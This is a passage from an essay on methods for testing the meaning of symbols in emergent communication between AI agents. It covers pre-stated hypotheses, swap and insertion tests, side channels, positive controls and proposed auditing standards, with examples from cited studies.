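A message's proposed meaning should be stated before testing because some patterns will appear by chance. With 10 symbols and 100 properties of a game, there are 1,000 possible pairings, and about 50 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The statement should include rival meanings and a pass mark. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) sets two pass marks for a protocol with seven possible symbols. Once we know an agent's state, its context may tell us at most 0.01 bits more about its message, out of a possible 2.81. Changing the agent's state should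 also change its usual message in at least 90% of cases.

A test of what a message means can set its pass mark too low. In *Speaking Your Language*, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) built a dictionary of learned messages and predicted that a receiver would do better than chance with messages taken from it. In their game, the receiver sees a full sequence of numbers, while the sender sees only a window of five places with the target blanked out. The sender has to indicate the target by its position, for example "two to the right of 18". Guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and trained pairs succeed more than 98%.

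| Messages taken from the dictionary | Average success | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Whole messages for places at or next to the ends | 90% | 94% |
| Whole messages for a number and its position | 36% | 37% |
| Combined messages, number part only | 22% | 28% |
| Combined messages, number and position parts | 30% | 78% |

The first row is good evidence that Lipinski and colleagues understood those messages, but these messages made up only about 1% of the vocabulary. The 36% in the second row beats chance but closes only about a fifth of the gap between guessing and the agents' own success rate. The 78% in the paper's summary comes from the best pair, and the average for that kind of message is 30%. The researchers also chose the dictionary's settings to maximise this success rate, so the rate would probably be somewhat lower on new messages. Lipinski and colleagues suggest that some symbols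 may depend on context, as when we say someone pilots a plane but not a car.

Side channels can be hard to notice. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) describes a game in which a sender sees a private label and a receiver must act on the sender's message. In an abandoned version, Liu hid the label for a control test, but the picture beside it still showed whether the number was even or odd. Real-valued signals could also bypass the discrete symbols. After Liu closed these routes, the receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true message and 50.0% of the time, the chance rate, with no message.

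For the third test, we take the replacement message from another game, so the runner never gets an unfamiliar input. Zhang and Emu also check that their replacement messages statistically resemble ordinary ones. In our game, a message from a random other game names the right site a quarter of the time by luck, so a runner that follows messages should win about 25% of games. In Liu's game, which has two labels, shuffled messages gave 50.3%. This shows that the receiver depends on the message, but it doesn't show what any particular symbol means.

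We can test directly whether symbol 7 sends the runner to the north site by inserting it in games where the goal is elsewhere. The runner will lose nearly all of these games whether it goes to the north site or gets lost, so we have to record where it goes. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar test for language models that exchange internal activations. The experimenters change one fact in the sender's table, keep the receiver's input the same, and check whether the answer follows the changed fact. Measuring the causal influence of communication can't replace this test, because it doesn't show whether a change in behaviour fits a proposed meaning.

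All the evidence so far also fits "go north", because a runner near the centre goes north whether 7 means that or reports that the goal is at the north site. If we start the runner at the northern edge, two squares north of the site, "go north" predicts that it stays put, and the report predicts that it moves south. A runner that stays put might simply be confused by the unfamiliar starting point, so we also send it the symbol for the south site. If it moves south with that symbol but stays put with 7, "go north" is the better reading. To separate the report from the order "go to the north site", which predicts the same moves in this test, we need a second receiver with another job, such as keeping away from the goal.

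Message 7 may track brightness that happened to accompany northern goals in training. To check, we could vary the noise test by showing the scout random pixels with a bright strip along the top. The scout has to send some message, so an occasional 7 would not show that it tracks brightness.

Pairing the scout with new partners tests whether its messages mean the same thing to other agents, which is a stronger claim than that they mean something to its own runner. If runners from other training runs go in any direction when they receive 7, it can still mean "the goal is in the north" between our scout and its own runner, as the low cross-play scores of other pairs suggest. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* uses mismatched partners for a different purpose. If agents gain from messages only with their own partner, the gain comes from what the messages convey to that partner,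 not merely from having a channel.

### Tests that can succeed

If symbol 7 fails a test, either the proposed meaning is wrong or the test is unable to detect a meaning. To tell which, we can plant a protocol whose meaning we already know and put it through the same tests. In our game we could write three scripts for the scout and train a new runner with each:

- one sends 3 whenever the goal is in the north, and another fixed symbol for each other site;
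- one sends the direction in which the runner should move from where it stands;
- one sends random symbols.

The tests should show that symbol 3 means "the goal is in the north" in the first case, "go north" in the second, and nothing in the third. We can't rely on a pass for symbol 7 if the tests find a meaning in random symbols, or on a failure if they miss the planted meaning. The second script checks that the test at the northern edge can detect "go north" when that is the right reading.

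Liu's study requires a claim to pass six stages in order: diversity, positive control, necessity, generalisation, causality and channel exclusivity. A positive control is a case that ought to pass. In the repaired game, the receiver was still at chance after 79 training updates, which looked like a failure of communication, but after 12,500 updates it was almost always right. A planted sender that uses a simple scripted code would help here too, since a receiver that can't learn that code in the time available can't be expected to learn an invented one.

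Liu also discarded an analysis of the mutual information between whole messages and the two labels. The result was 1 bit, the maximum. But when almost every message occurs only once, each one seems to identify its label perfectly, so a script that sends long random messages would also have scored about 1 bit.

In the final version, Liu ran the game six times with 100,000 decisions each. Replacing the message while holding the receiver's situation fixed changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average. Liu states that this does not show that the symbols have a meaning people can interpret. In a game with two labels, it shows that the receiver acts differently depending on the message, but a code for some incidental property of the picture could produce the same result.

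### Standards for grounding claims

Two recent proposals try to turn such tests into a standard. Quigley and Maynard have the auditor first declare a kind of meaning, a target for each symbol and a measure of error. The audit then has five parts:

- where the mechanisms that link symbols to meanings came from, and whether they belong to the agent or to the auditor's equipment;
- whether single symbols have the declared meanings;
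- whether combinations do, and whether the mechanism contributes to success and was kept in training for that reason;
- how much the meanings move under disturbance;
- whether the agent combines its own meanings by the declared rule and copes with new combinations.

In an audit of the agent that follows two-word commands, researchers shifted the agent's internal state by a fixed amount and measured how far its interpretation of a command moved. Shifts in random directions moved it by 0.095 units on average, but a shift in the worst direction moved it by 0.840, more than the 0.5 that separated success from failure. Random tests of symbol 7 could likewise miss a rare situation in which its apparent meaning fails.

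Their audit also does not follow its own advice in one respect. They set a threshold for the effect of disabling a mechanism but none for accuracy, disturbance or composition, so they describe those results without giving a verdict.

*What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 105 papers on robots and simulated agents that use language, and records what evidence each paper gave for its claims.

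| Evidence | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Changing the language-based part changes behaviour | 92.4% |
| A comparison isolates the claimed role from its main alternative | 81.0% |
| Someone checks the content against the agent's surroundings | 72.4% |
| An observed outcome leads to a revision that changes a later attempt | 28.6% |

Guo and colleagues also list four common mistakes: taking readable text as evidence that the text is correct or used, a revised plan as evidence of corrected behaviour, task success as evidence that language helped, and a close link to movement as evidence of better grounding. They propose a "claim–evidence contract", in which a claim goes no further than the last link in the chain that the evidence covers. Their shares describe only papers in which they could trace a path from language to behaviour, and one author did most of the coding, with no measure of agreement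 between coders.

The two proposals would treat symbol 7 differently. Guo and colleagues would ask what the researchers claim the symbol does and whether their comparisons rule out the main alternative. If the researchers claimed only that 7 guides the runner, the swap and insertion tests could be enough. Quigley and Maynard would require a declared target, which makes the choice between "the goal is in the north" and "go north" explicit. Two auditors could get different results for the same agent if one declared places as the meanings and the other declared directions. Neither proposal's list includes a test with unfamiliar partners, which is essential if the claim is about a language.

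### What the tests cannot remove

One objection is that the observers supply the meaning. Harnad and Müller raised versions of this objection, and Quigley and Maynard accept that declaring a standard openly doesn't answer it. An agent's behavior may fit an analyst's interpretation even if that interpretation doesn't capture what the agent's symbols are about.

The insertion test is a partial answer, because the receiver's behavior can contradict the analyst's interpretation. We can also give a second analyst the same messages with their scenes shuffled. If that analyst produces an equally convincing dictionary, the first dictionary is weak evidence of what the messages mean. In both tests, though, we still choose the categories. The scout's category might be "the top third of the picture" rather than "north". To find out, we could put goals at sites between north and east and see where the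 scout switches from symbol 7 to another symbol.

Several meanings may also survive every test, as we would expect from Quine's argument. With four sites, "the goal is in the north" and "the goal is at none of the other three sites" always agree. A fifth site at the centre would separate them if the scout used 7 for it, but another pair of readings would then remain. Researchers can report every surviving reading and the situations they tested. This matters most when someone uses the agents in a new setting, because readings that agreed on the old field may differ on the new one.

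The third objection is that testing replacements takes too much computation. Symbol 7 is one of ten, but Lipinski and colleagues' senders had 26³ = 17,576 possible messages. Testing every replacement of one message by another would take about 309 million pairs, before varying the context or the partner. Some discovery methods have similar limits. Boldt and Mortensen considered searching more thoroughly for units, but their attempts took too long to run.

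Sampling makes testing manageable if the claim is statistical. If 300 randomly chosen uses of a dictionary all pass, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of uses, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But a random sample contains mostly common messages, so it will probably miss a warning that agents send once in 10,000 games. We can add tests of rare messages, starting with those that would do the most harm if we misread them.

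Running the tests in this order also saves work. Swapping recorded messages and inserting a chosen symbol need no new training, whereas silent teams and new partners need many training runs. If the swap shows that the runner ignores symbol 7, training 25 more runners to find out whether they understand it is unnecessary.
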